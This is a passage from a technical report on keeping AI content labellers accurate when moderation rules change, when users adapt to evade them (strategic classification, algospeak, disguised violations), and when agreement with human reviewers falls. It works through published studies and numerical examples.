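These figures do not measure how often CoPE reverses its label when the policy reverses. A model that rarely does so can still have a high F1 if most texts have the same label under most versions of a policy. On Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset, two models with fixed categories scored 0.82 and 0.83, almost as high as CoPE and GPT-4o, which both scored 0.84. The policy versions left out of training were also variations on policies that CoPE was trained on, and the team avoided rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim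 is true. CoPE's results are encouraging for clear English policies similar to those in its training, but many real rules are vaguer, and GPT-4o is no longer a demanding comparison.

### Rules as instructions or as examples

A company can convey a rule to an AI labeller through written instructions or through examples of past decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the social network Bluesky. Members of the research team labelled 4,000 posts under Bluesky's policy. Some models then received the written policy, and others received examples of earlier decisions.

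On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best F1 was 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples, both from Gemini 3.5. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Only 2.7% of the posts broke the rules, so catching one more violation would change F1 by about 0.02, and the experiment is too small to show whether instructions or examples are more accurate. Using examples cost about three times as much with the commercial models and took more than six times as much processing time with the open ones.

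This comparison doesn't show which method adapts better to a new rule, because Bluesky's policy stayed the same. Examples would take more work to update, though, because someone must find and relabel every one that the new rule affects.

Models flagged far more posts than people did when the prompt contained only short descriptions of each label. Adding the detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. A company that gives its labeller only a summary of a new rule should therefore expect it to flag too many posts.

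Majumdar and colleagues also asked models to cite the parts of the policy that supported their labels. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. Some of those rules may not have applied to any post, and a model's citations may not show what influenced its label. But if a model consistently overlooks a rule, editing that rule won't change its labels.

Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognise unsafe content, did much worse than the general-purpose model it came from, with an F1 of 0.14 compared with 0.44 on the random posts. It still did worse when given Bluesky's full policy. Its score of 1.6 on PolicyShiftBench fits the same pattern. A labeller can be given a policy in its prompt and still label mainly by the categories it was trained on.

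### Wording, length and position

Editing a prompt can also change labels that should have stayed the same. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 playlist requests that a music platform's moderators had labelled. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same policy in several styles, including a concise version, a verbose one and one with headings and bullet points. The structured version gave the highest accuracy and the verbose one the lowest, although all the versions contained similar information. Whether the policy was in plain text, XML, YAML or JSON also affected the results.

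The model labelled some requests differently under two versions of the prompt that gave almost the same accuracy. It was right 78.90% of the time with the version that had altered punctuation and 78.97% with the concise version, a difference that chance could easily produce. A company that compared only the accuracy of its old and new prompts would miss the changed labels.

Palla and colleagues also lengthened the policy in stages by adding facts and examples, as a platform might over several years. Average accuracy rose, but some categories gained more than others. Because the researchers added material throughout the policy, the test can't show whether a new sentence about one kind of content affects labels for another.

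The GPT-4o-mini study did not test whether a clause's position in the policy matters, but it cites earlier work in which models did worse when relevant information moved to another place in a long input. A clause in the middle of a long policy might therefore have less effect than the same clause at the start. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may be less sensitive. In the Bluesky study, 95–96% of a model's labels stayed the same as the researchers added rationale and detail to the policy. When under 3% of posts are violations, however, changes to 4% of labels could still alter most of the flags.

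Neumann and colleagues object that a prompt cannot guarantee a model's behaviour. A general-purpose model also receives instructions from its developer, which take priority over a platform's policy and which the platform may not know. They recommend testing how changes to the prompt affect labels, but argue that AI should only assist human decisions, because people must be able to appeal to someone who is responsible. Their paper presents no experiment, so it does not estimate how often other instructions override a policy. The problem is probably smaller for a company that runs an open-weight model and writes the whole prompt itself.

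### Changing precedents instead of the prompt

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a labeller whose prompt and weights stay fixed when the rule changes. The paper comes from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the app RedNote. The system stores posts that moderators have already labelled, called precedents. For each new post, a language model extracts suspicious phrases, the main claim, the topic and the style of expression. The system converts this description into a list of numbers and finds the 16 precedents with the most similar descriptions.

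Each of these precedents counts as one vote for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity varies by precedent, because some are a good guide only to posts that closely resemble them. The label with the most votes wins, and if no precedent is similar enough, the post goes to a person. To change the rule, moderators search for the precedents that the change affects and relabel them.

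The researchers tested the system on posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then added four exemptions, including one for factual discussion of one individual that does not generalise to a whole sex. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The next table shows average recall across the four levels on 5,000 test posts.

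| Labeller | Original rule (%) | Revised rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG, a trained model that also retrieves examples | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8 | 46.1 |

CaseLaw lost about one point, while two of the other labellers lost more than ten, which is about what one would expect if they had kept applying the old rule. They would then have performed as before on the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same and got most of the others wrong. For the trained model, that would give a score of roughly 61–66%. The comparison favours CaseLaw if only its precedents received the new labels, since the trained model might also have recovered if retrained on those labels.

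The prompted model's result does not show that editing a prompt fails. The model already scored below 50% before the revision, so the topic was a bigger problem than the revision. The model also received no examples, whereas CaseLaw had 40,000 labelled precedents.

The method needs many human labels, although Lu and colleagues call it training-free. If the revision affected the precedents in the same proportion as the whole dataset, about 8,000 of them needed a new label. Any precedent that moderators miss will still count as a vote for its old label. Performance also depends on how evenly the precedents are spread across labels. With the total number of precedents unchanged, average F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many as the rarest. A rule change that moves many precedents to the same label could create such an imbalance.

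The model that describes each post stays fixed, so if a new rule depends on a detail the descriptions leave out, relabelling precedents can't make the system take account of it. The four exemptions evidently caused little trouble of this kind, but they all concern one topic on one platform.

### Contract playbooks

All these experiments concern content moderation, and none uses a contract playbook. Song and colleagues say the formats PolicyShiftBench does not cover include policies written like legal documents. The results of these experiments cannot be assumed to apply to contract playbooks, because playbook rules are often more exact than moderation rules and contracts are much longer than posts.

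Lawyers could easily design a similar test for an NDA checker. They could raise the rule's maximum period for confirming an oral disclosure from ten days to thirty, then run the checker on the same NDAs under both versions. Clauses that allow eleven to thirty days should change from flagged to acceptable, and no others should change. The lawyers could also try an unusual maximum, such as three days, to see whether the model relies on what is customary instead of the written rule.

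PolicyGuard, the NDA checker, applies its rules with a logic solver, which suggests a way to reduce the risk. If the language model only reports the number of days, a programmer can change the limit in the solver, which will apply it exactly. This works for definite facts, but the model still has to interpret terms such as "reasonable efforts", and a new reading of those would have to go into its instructions.

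### Signs that a labeller follows only part of a new rule

A labeller that has partly adopted a new rule makes most of its additional errors on items whose correct label changed. In the earlier example, the new rule changed the correct label of 600 of the 10,000 calibration items. Suppose the labeller follows the new rule on half of those 600 and the old rule on the other half, with its usual error rates under each rule.

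| Labeller's behaviour | Errors on the 600 changed items | Errors on the 9,400 unchanged items | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old rule | 91% | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| Follows the new rule half the time | 48% | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| Follows the new rule | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

When the labeller follows the new rule half the time, its overall error rate rises by less than three points, which might look like ordinary decline. But its error rate is about eight times as high on items affected by the rule change as on other items. Some excess is normal, so it is useful to compare the rate on the affected items with the labeller's rate on the same items before the revision, which was 9%.

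With a yes-or-no rule, every error on an item whose correct label has changed matches the old label, because that is the only wrong answer. The direction of the errors can help show whether a labeller still follows the old rule only when there are more than two labels. For example, RedNote's exemptions moved posts to lower levels of risk. A labeller that still followed the old rule would rate exempt posts too high, whereas ordinary mistakes would include ratings that were too high and too low.

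Changing a prompt's wording or length can affect how the labeller applies the clauses that stayed the same, so those clauses need a separate check. In live traffic, errors on them could outnumber the errors from failing to adopt the new rule. Suppose the rule changes the correct label for 50 of 10,000 live posts. A labeller that follows the new rule half the time would make about 25 errors on those posts. If the new prompt also made it wrongly flag another 1% of the remaining posts, that would add nearly 100 errors.

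To check whether a revised prompt changes labels it should not affect, a company can run the old and new prompts on items outside the scope of the revision and count how many labels differ. Running the old prompt twice on the same items shows how many labels differ even when the prompt stays the same. Neither count requires new human labels, but people still have to decide which of the changed labels are wrong.

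## Adversarial adaptation: people change what they submit because of the labeller

A platform would face new slang and revised rules even if people labelled every post. Adversarial adaptation is different because the labeller causes it. The labels it gives this month affect what users submit next month.

### A game around a threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant may then change an item before Jury classifies it. In the paper's opening example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if schools selected pupils by that number, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

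Changing an item costs something. Let v(x′) be what the labeller's decision on item x′ is worth to the person who submits it, and c(x, x′) the cost of turning the original item x into x′. That person submits whichever x′ maximises

v(x′) − c(x, x′)

Suppose a labeller gives each post a risk score between 0 and 1 and flags scores of 0.6 or more. A pass is worth 1 unit of effort to the person posting, a flag is worth 0, and lowering the score by 0.1 takes 0.5 units. Lowering a post from 0.75 to just below 0.6 takes about 0.75 units, which is less than the pass is worth. Starting from 0.85 takes about 1.25 units, which is more. People whose posts score at least 0.6 but less than 0.8 therefore lower them to just below 0.6, and everyone else leaves their post alone.

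If the company knows these costs, it can anticipate the move by lowering the threshold to 0.4. Nobody whose post starts at 0.6 or above then gains by altering it to pass. People whose posts start between 0.4 and 0.6, which we can assume are allowed, can still pass by lowering their scores a little. In the model, the labeller now gets every original post right, but people in this range have to alter harmless posts. Any of them who don't know about the new threshold, or don't bother, will have an allowed post flagged.

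This remedy depends heavily on the cost of changing a post. If better writing tools reduced that cost from 5 to 2 per unit, a post could profitably move by up to 0.5, enough for every post above a threshold of 0.6 to get below it. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of what each change would cost a spammer. Removing a link to malware, for example, has a high cost because the message then loses its purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the cost model had substantial errors.

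In the score example, the cost depends only on how far the score falls. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a broader class of simple costs, but show that with general costs even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can also be intractable to find a rule that is only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. Both intractability results concern worst cases and rest on standard assumptions in complexity theory, so a company may still find a rule that works well enough.

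### Disguise and compliance

In the game, Contestant's changes never affect the correct label, because Jury wants to classify the original item. In moderation, an edit can change the correct label. If someone deletes a threat from a post before submitting it, the post no longer breaks the rule, and the labeller is right to pass it. If they keep the threat but make it harder for the labeller to recognise, the correct label is still "violates".

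Contract clauses can change in the same two ways. A supplier whose NDA exceeds the customer's ten-day limit for confirming oral disclosures may shorten the period to ten days, which makes the clause acceptable. Getting suppliers to do this is one purpose of a playbook. Or the supplier may reword the clause so that it has the same legal effect but the checker fails to recognise it.

Flags decrease both when users comply with the rules and when they disguise violations, and the two changes can produce the same scores. When 100 posts move below the threshold, the labeller makes no new errors if the writers all complied, but 100 new errors if every post is a disguised violation. Someone has to read the posts to find out which happened.

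Disguise also changes how likely a post with a given score is to break the rule. Suppose 200 posts a day used to score just below the threshold, and 20 of them, or 10%, broke the rule. If 60 disguised violations join them, 80 out of 260 break it, or 31%. The threshold the company chose from its calibration set no longer gives the same error rate. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) therefore describes manipulation as a change in P(y | x), where x is only the features an algorithm observes, not the whole post.

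### When retraining settles down

The usual response to adaptation is to retrain the labeller on recent items. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines whether this process ever ends. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case in which people change their features while the correct answers stay the same.

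Let D(θ) be the distribution of items and correct labels that results when a company uses a model with parameters θ. In each round of retraining, the company chooses the parameters that would have done best on the data produced under the previous model:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the expected loss on D(θ(t))

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

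ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The loss function must curve upwards everywhere with strength at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its original value or less.

Without these conditions, retraining may go on forever. In a moderation version of one of the paper's examples, a labeller estimates what share of posts containing a certain phrase are spam, and the platform removes all of them if the estimate is at least one half. Spammers then stop using the phrase, and the true share falls to 0. After the labeller is retrained, the platform allows the phrase, spammers start using it again, and the share rises to 1. The estimate keeps switching between 0 and 1, so each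 retrained labeller fits the previous data perfectly but is wrong about the posts that follow.

A stable model may not be a good one, because it only has to be the best available model for the data that results from its own use. A company could therefore settle on a labeller that many people have learned to get past. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model is close to the best possible one if changing the model changes the data only slightly and the loss function meets certain conditions.

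Production labellers are unlikely to meet all these requirements. The loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex in its weights, and a team that edits a prompt isn't following this procedure. The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whereas people may need months to learn what a labeller lets through. It also assumes that the company retrains on a fair sample of everything people submit. If reviewers look only at flagged posts, the disguised violations that got through never enter the training data.

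A newer theorem, in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), is more encouraging. It assumes that part of what a model predicts, such as an item's intrinsic quality, doesn't depend on the model. Retraining with suitable regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme parameters) then converges towards that part, however strongly the model influences the rest. In moderation, the independent part might be something a violating post needs, such as the spammer's link. The theorem doesn't show that a particular labeller can observe this part.

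### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested adaptation with real money in an experiment involving 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded how participants used their phones, as lenders in several developing countries do to set credit limits.

The researchers paid participants to change particular habits, for example by making more calls in a week, to estimate how hard each habit was to change. Outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming, and text messages were easier to change than calls. The average length of calls was also easier to change than how much the length varied. The researchers then built a decision rule that accounted for these differences and compared it with rules from standard machine learning.

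In the main test, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some received more information about the decision rule than others. Disclosing the rule reduced predictive performance by an average of 23% for standard methods and by about 8% for the cost-aware rule.

Björkegren and colleagues assigned incentives at random, so their experiment is stronger evidence that people respond to a decision rule than studies that only observe a platform. The sizes of the losses don't transfer to moderation or contract review, though, because the app scored phone habits rather than text, and people were openly invited to mislead it, with no penalty for trying.

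The same researchers criticise the common practice of keeping a rule secret and retraining periodically. In their simulations, this retraining sometimes performed poorly and converged slowly or not at all. Secrecy can also fail suddenly. In a study they cite from Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a social programme, and the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

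### Restricted tags and algospeak

Much of the evidence from social media concerns communities that promote eating disorders. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied what happened after Instagram restricted some of these communities' tags. Members began to use variant spellings. The university's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts under the variants mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community. The researchers suggested making the tags searchable again but showing links to organisations that offer help.

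The most committed members, whose posts were already more extreme, may have been the most likely to adopt the new spellings, so the restriction may not have made anyone's posts worse. Either way, a labeller that relied on the original tags would miss some of the most serious posts.

People also change spellings for reasons other than avoiding moderation. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts and found that spelling variation in this community grew more frequent over time. They point out that distinctive language helps a group build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. Some of the variation might therefore be ordinary language change, a form of input shift, that would have developed without any restriction.

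Nearly ten years later, *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how adaptation in these communities extends beyond text to images and sounds that carry meaning for members but not for outsiders. A labeller that reads only captions cannot detect these messages. Even one that processes video needs current information about what the images mean, as do the people who supply its reference labels.

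"Algospeak" is language that people alter to get past automated moderation while keeping it understandable to their audience. The need to be understood limits how much they can alter. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) found in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that heavier rewording lowered detection by language models but also made the message harder to understand, although they tested understanding on models rather than people. In strategic classification, losing part of the audience counts as part of the cost of altering the message.

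People adapt to what they believe a labeller does, and that belief may be wrong. Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* studied captions on more than 200,000 film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels. Most of the creators are also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, so they may have altered captions to get past Douyin's moderation and then reused them on YouTube. If so, one company's labeller can receive text that people wrote to evade another company's.

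Many people who adapt are not breaking any rule. In the University of Illinois interview *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), a researcher reports that TikTok users of all backgrounds censor their own language, and that people from marginalised groups expressed the most fear of suppression. TikTok does not publish the statistics needed to check whether that fear is justified. News organisations also adapt. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, a manager at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team now alters sensitive words so that its reporting stays up.

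A labeller that treats altered words as evidence of a violation would penalise these users. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts are violations, and altered words appear in a third of the violating posts and 1% of the allowed ones. About 67 violating posts and 98 allowed ones would then contain altered words. If the labeller flagged them all, about six in ten flags would be wrong.

Adaptation may also be concentrated among a few people. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that a small group of users accounted for most of the messages that the gaming platform's system masked. The researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users to see how they tried to get around the masking. But the sample included only users with at least seven masked messages, so it would have missed anyone who had evaded the system almost completely.

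### Content just inside the rules

Posts that almost break a rule can look like the result of adaptation. In *Detection and Measurement of Near-Policy-Violating Content in Online Platforms*, Ordorica, Kiyantseva and colleagues studied such posts at Pinterest, including racy images and low-quality AI-generated pictures. The team plotted how many images received each score from Pinterest's existing models for features such as raciness or gore. The distributions often had several peaks, and the team took one to represent borderline content. They set a threshold below that peak, looser than the one used for removal, and added images similar to those they had found.

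A small share of the images accounted for a large share of the views of borderline content, but removing only a handful of them would make little difference. The paper also notes that platforms such as Facebook and YouTube say engagement tends to rise as content approaches the limit of what a policy allows.

The study doesn't show that people created the cluster by responding to a labeller. Creators may make racy pictures because they attract viewers, without knowing or caring where the threshold is. A scoring model may also give middling scores to a whole category of harmless images, such as swimwear. If the images are within the rules, the labeller is right to pass them. A company could conclude that adaptation was the cause only if it knew what the distribution looked like before it began enforcing the threshold, or saw the cluster move when the threshold moved.

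### Company reports written for machines

The best evidence about formal documents comes from finance. Many investors use software to read the reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied whether companies write differently when they expect machines to read their reports. They estimated machine readership partly by counting downloads by computers that fetched filings in large batches.

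Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process. In the paper's 2022 draft, a rise of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Other downloads had no meaningful relation to machine readability. This kind of adaptation helps everyone who uses the software, so there is no reason to prevent it.

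Changes in tone are more worrying. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial writing, which became widely used in investors' software. Cao and colleagues compared companies in the top and bottom thirds by machine downloads. Until 2010, the two groups' use of the listed words, relative to words in an older, general-purpose Harvard dictionary, followed parallel trends. After 2011, companies with many machine readers cut back on the newly listed words, but not on words that only the Harvard dictionary treated as negative.

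Companies were most plausibly responding to the list, given the timing and the fact that a general move towards cheerful writing would have affected both sets of words. A similar pattern appeared after Google released the language model BERT in 2018. The negative sentiment that BERT detects fell further among companies whose investors had more AI capability. Companies that needed outside finance suppressed negative words more, and companies more likely to be sued did so less, as one would expect if they were weighing the benefits against the risks.

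The study shows that organisations with lawyers and compliance departments will adjust their wording for an automated reader. It doesn't establish how often the software reached a wrong conclusion, because a company can avoid a listed word and still describe its finances accurately, and tone, unlike a policy violation, has no correct label.

### Contract drafters

No published study appears to examine whether people who draft contracts change their wording because the other side uses an AI checker. The closest evidence is the filings study, but companies publish filings for thousands of readers and can look up the word lists those readers use. A contract usually goes to one counterparty, whose playbook and software are private.

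Some drafters still get enough feedback to learn from. A software supplier may send the same template to hundreds of customers and see which clauses come back with changes. If it keeps the wording that attracts the fewest objections, its template will gradually move towards what the checkers pass, even if nobody at the supplier knows that AI is involved. Smaller companies that negotiate a few contracts a year would learn much less.

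Drafters also have a reason not to disguise a clause. In many countries, a court interpreting an ambiguous term can read it against the party that wrote it. This may restrain drafters, as the risk of lawsuits seems to restrain companies in their filings. Much of the adaptation in contracts could therefore be genuine compliance, but nobody has measured how much.

### What adaptation does to the metrics

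The labeller from the earlier examples flags 90% of violating posts and passes 95% of allowed ones. At 2% prevalence, 200 out of 10,000 posts are violations. Suppose a third of the people behind them adapt, and the labeller's recall on their posts falls to 0.3. On the other violating posts it remains 0.9, so overall recall is

(2/3 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.3) = 0.70

The next table shows what this does to the counts and metrics if nothing else changes.

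| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 60 |
| Allowed posts wrongly flagged | 490 | 490 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Raw agreement | 0.949 | 0.945 |
| Precision | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The labeller now misses three times as many violations, but raw agreement falls by less than half a percentage point because the 40 additional misses are 0.4% of all posts. AC1 also barely changes. Kappa and precision fall noticeably, though both would also fall if violations became rarer.

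A company that checks only flagged posts would see confirmed violations drop from 180 to 140 and would probably conclude, wrongly, that it had deterred people from breaking the rules. If people had really posted fewer violations, 156 instead of 200, the unchanged labeller would have flagged about 140 of them, along with 492 allowed posts, so the flagged posts would have looked almost the same. But the posts that the labeller passed would have contained about 16 violations instead of the actual 60.

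Appeals don't help find these posts, since nobody appeals against a pass. User reports may help when a post has a victim or an unwilling audience, but members of a group that wants the content have little reason to report it. To estimate the misses, people have to label a random sample of the posts the labeller passed. The sample has to be large because violations are rare among these posts, at 0.2% before adaptation and 0.6% after. Prevalence figures will also be too low if they are corrected with the recall measured before adaptation.

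The reviewers also have to recognise the disguised violations. If they mistook all 67 adapted violations for allowed posts, they would count only the other 133 as violations. The labeller flags 120 of those, so its measured recall would still be 0.90. An audit would find nothing wrong because the reviewers and the labeller had missed the same violations.

### Timing and bunching

The timing of a change can help show that people are responding to the labeller. Adaptation should follow an event that gave people a reason to adapt, such as a launch, a lower threshold or a leaked rule, whereas new slang spreads independently of such events. A company that introduces the labeller in one country six months before another can check whether disguised posts appear earlier in the first country. After a repair, recall on adapted posts should rise and then fall again as people find something else that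 works. Timing can mislead, though, because companies often introduce a new labeller and a new rule together. Creators may also adapt before a launch because of their experience on another platform, as Zhao's captions suggest.

The company can also look for signs of adaptation in the distribution of scores, which requires no human labels. When people adapt as in the threshold example, too many posts score just below the threshold and too few just above it, a pattern called bunching. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and each band of 0.05 between 0.55 and 0.80 used to contain 100 posts. If a quarter of the posts in the four bands above the threshold move just below it, the band from 0.55 to 0.60 grows to 200 posts and each of the four bands shrinks to 75.

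Bunching can also have innocent causes. Language models often report round confidence scores, which can create a spike near the threshold. Running the same model on posts from before the launch would show whether the spike was already there. People who comply with the rules may also make only the smallest change that gets their post through, so reviewers still have to label a sample of the posts just below the threshold to learn how many are violations.

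The absence of bunching is weaker evidence that users aren't adapting. Scores bunch when people can lower them gradually and know roughly where the threshold is, but most users see only whether their post stayed up. A disguise that the labeller can't detect may also lower a post's score from 0.9 to 0.1 in one step. The post is then among thousands of harmless ones with low scores, where only a random audit is likely to find it.

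## Telling the causes of a fall in agreement apart

A company that sees agreement fall on live items needs to know why, because each cause requires a different repair. It might have to label new material, rewrite the prompt for a new rule, search for disguised violations or go back to an earlier model version. Five measurements help narrow down the cause. Most of them keep part of the system fixed, so that any difference must come from the rest.

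### Five readings

The company can start by rerunning the labeller on its anchor items, a fixed set that it first labelled at calibration. A few labels usually differ between runs of the same version, so the company needs to know how many to expect. If more than that differ, the labeller has changed. Comparing the labels one by one is better than comparing overall agreement with the reference, because two versions of a yes-or-no labeller could each agree with the reference on 94% of items and still differ from each other on up to 12%.

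Anchor items should pass through the whole pipeline, as live items do. If the company stored the anchors only as finished prompts, a fault that removed captions from incoming posts would affect live items but not the anchors.

People then label the same anchor items under the current rule, without seeing the old labels. Comparing the two sets of human labels shows how much the human standard has changed, regardless of the AI labeller's output.

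In a random audit, two people and the labeller separately label items drawn at random from live traffic. This measures how often the labeller currently agrees with people and how often the two people agree with each other. Tian and colleagues consider reviewers' consistency (agreement with each other) together with their correctness (agreement with experts). If reviewers agree with each other but not with experts, they have probably all misunderstood the policy in the same way. Disagreement among reviewers suggests an ambiguous policy or poor training.

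The audit's reference labels must be as good as those used for calibration. Suppose a labeller agrees with experts on 86.5% of items, and an ordinary reviewer makes independent mistakes on 5% of items. The labeller would agree with that reviewer only about 83% of the time. A company that calibrated against experts but audited with ordinary reviewers would therefore see agreement fall by more than three points even without drift. Pinterest ranks policy writers as its most trustworthy source of labels, followed by specialists, then lead reviewers, then ordinary reviewers and models.

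Reweighting predicts what agreement would be if only the proportions of items had changed. As with the disagreement rate earlier, each group's calibration result is weighted by the group's current share of live items. If the prediction matches the audit, the new proportions are enough to explain the fall. Raw agreement within a group also depends on the share of its posts that are violations, so the prediction will be wrong if that share has changed. If the audit is large enough, the company can correct for this by treating violating and allowed posts as separate groups.

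The last check is whether the errors are misses or wrong flags, what scores the labeller gave, and when the errors began. When the labeller has missed a violation, someone can also rewrite the post in plain words and run it again. If the labeller now flags the post, the original wording caused the miss, but this test can't show whether that wording was a deliberate disguise or new slang.

These comparisons depend on good records. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the threshold and the version of the grading model with every audited sample, so that engineers can trace a change in error rates to a model update, a shift in inputs or a revised rule. It also advises keeping each reviewer's original label, the final label and the version of the rule. These records won't show a model change if the provider replaces the model without changing its public name,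 which is one reason to rerun anchors even when nothing appears to have changed.

### The pattern each cause leaves

The table shows what to expect when a single cause has lowered agreement.

| Cause | Labeller rerun on anchors | Anchors relabelled by people | Prediction from reweighting | Random audit | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift: known kinds in new proportions | Same labels | Same labels | Matches the audit | Lower agreement overall, similar within each group | Same kinds as before |
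| Input shift: new kinds of item | Same labels | Same labels | Too high | Low agreement on the new items, sometimes between people too | Misses or wrong flags, from when the material appeared |
| Task-definition shift | Same labels | New labels where the rule changed | Too high with old human labels, about right with new ones | Lower agreement once reviewers switch | Mostly wrong flags after a looser rule, mostly misses after a stricter one |
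| Adversarial adaptation | Same labels | Same labels | Slightly too high | More violations among passed items | Mostly misses, after a launch or repair, with scores just below the threshold or very low |
| Labeller change | Different labels | Same labels | Too high with the old model labels, about right with the rerun ones | Lower agreement, often in many groups | Misses or wrong flags, starting on the day of the change |

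New material and adversarial adaptation give almost the same results in the first three readings, so telling them apart depends mostly on the errors. The evidence from errors is the weakest, because missed violations are rare and hard to find.

### A worked case

Suppose a platform calibrated its labeller on 2,000 posts, which also serve as its anchor items. Agreement with experts was 0.94. Since then an election campaign has begun, and the platform has revised its rule on insults. The labeller still uses the old prompt.

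The labeller gives the anchor posts the same labels as before, apart from the few that normally vary, so it has not changed. The platform then works out the current mix of posts, and experts relabel all 2,000 under the revised rule.

| Group | Share at calibration | Share now | Agreement with old human labels | Agreement with new human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby posts | 80% | 50% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
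| Personal arguments | 15% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Political posts | 5% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| All posts, calibration mix | | | 0.940 | 0.925 |
| All posts, current mix | | | 0.904 | 0.865 |

With the old labels and the current mix, predicted agreement is

(0.50 × 0.96) + (0.30 × 0.88) + (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.904

The new mix therefore accounts for a fall of 3.6 points. Using the new human labels lowers the prediction by another 3.9 points, to 0.865. In an audit of 1,000 random live posts, experts settled any disagreement between the two reviewers. The labeller's agreement with the audited labels was 0.86, which leaves half a point of the fall unexplained.

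The unexplained half point is well within sampling error. The audit result alone could be off by about two points in either direction, and the prediction is also uncertain, partly because only 100 of the calibration posts were political. With both included, the 95% interval for the unexplained part runs from a further loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 2.6. The changes in the mix and the rule are enough to explain the fall, but something else may have contributed.

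Users adapting to the labeller could easily account for part of the fall in agreement. In the earlier example, users who adapted tripled the number of missed violations, while raw agreement fell by only 0.4 points. The platform therefore still has to examine the violations its labeller missed, even if the other numbers seem to explain the fall.

The unexplained half point could also come from a ten-point fall confined to one post in 20, which an average would hide. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a statistical test for this problem. It first checks whether any sufficiently large group has suffered an unacceptable loss of performance because the inputs changed or because the relation between inputs and correct answers changed. If so, it looks for a few variables that could explain the loss. Users choose the smallest group and the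 smallest loss that matter in advance, to avoid alarms about trivial changes.

### Why the split depends on the order

The worked case changed the mix first and the rule second, in the same order that Singh and colleagues use to divide an average loss. Economists have made similar calculations for decades. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* connects these calculations with the Oaxaca-Blinder method of 1973, which splits a difference in outcome between two groups into a part due to their characteristics and a part due to how those characteristics relate to that outcome.

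Reversing the order divides the loss differently. At the calibration mix, the new rule lowers agreement from 0.940 to 0.925, a loss of 1.5 points. Changing the mix afterwards lowers it to 0.865, a further loss of 6.0 points. The total is the same, but the rule's share drops from 52% to 20%. The rule change affects only arguments and political posts, which made up a fifth of the calibration set but now make up half of live traffic. Part of the loss therefore occurs only because both the mix and the rule changed, and that part is counted under whichever change is applied second.

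*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes this problem for medical images, and *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) notes it for forecasts of credit losses. A common solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a total among contributors by averaging each one's effect over every possible order.

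With two causes there are only two orders to average. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) works through an example with two types of account, in which the effect of a new mix is the change in shares multiplied by the average of the old and new gaps between the types. For any number of groups, the calculation becomes

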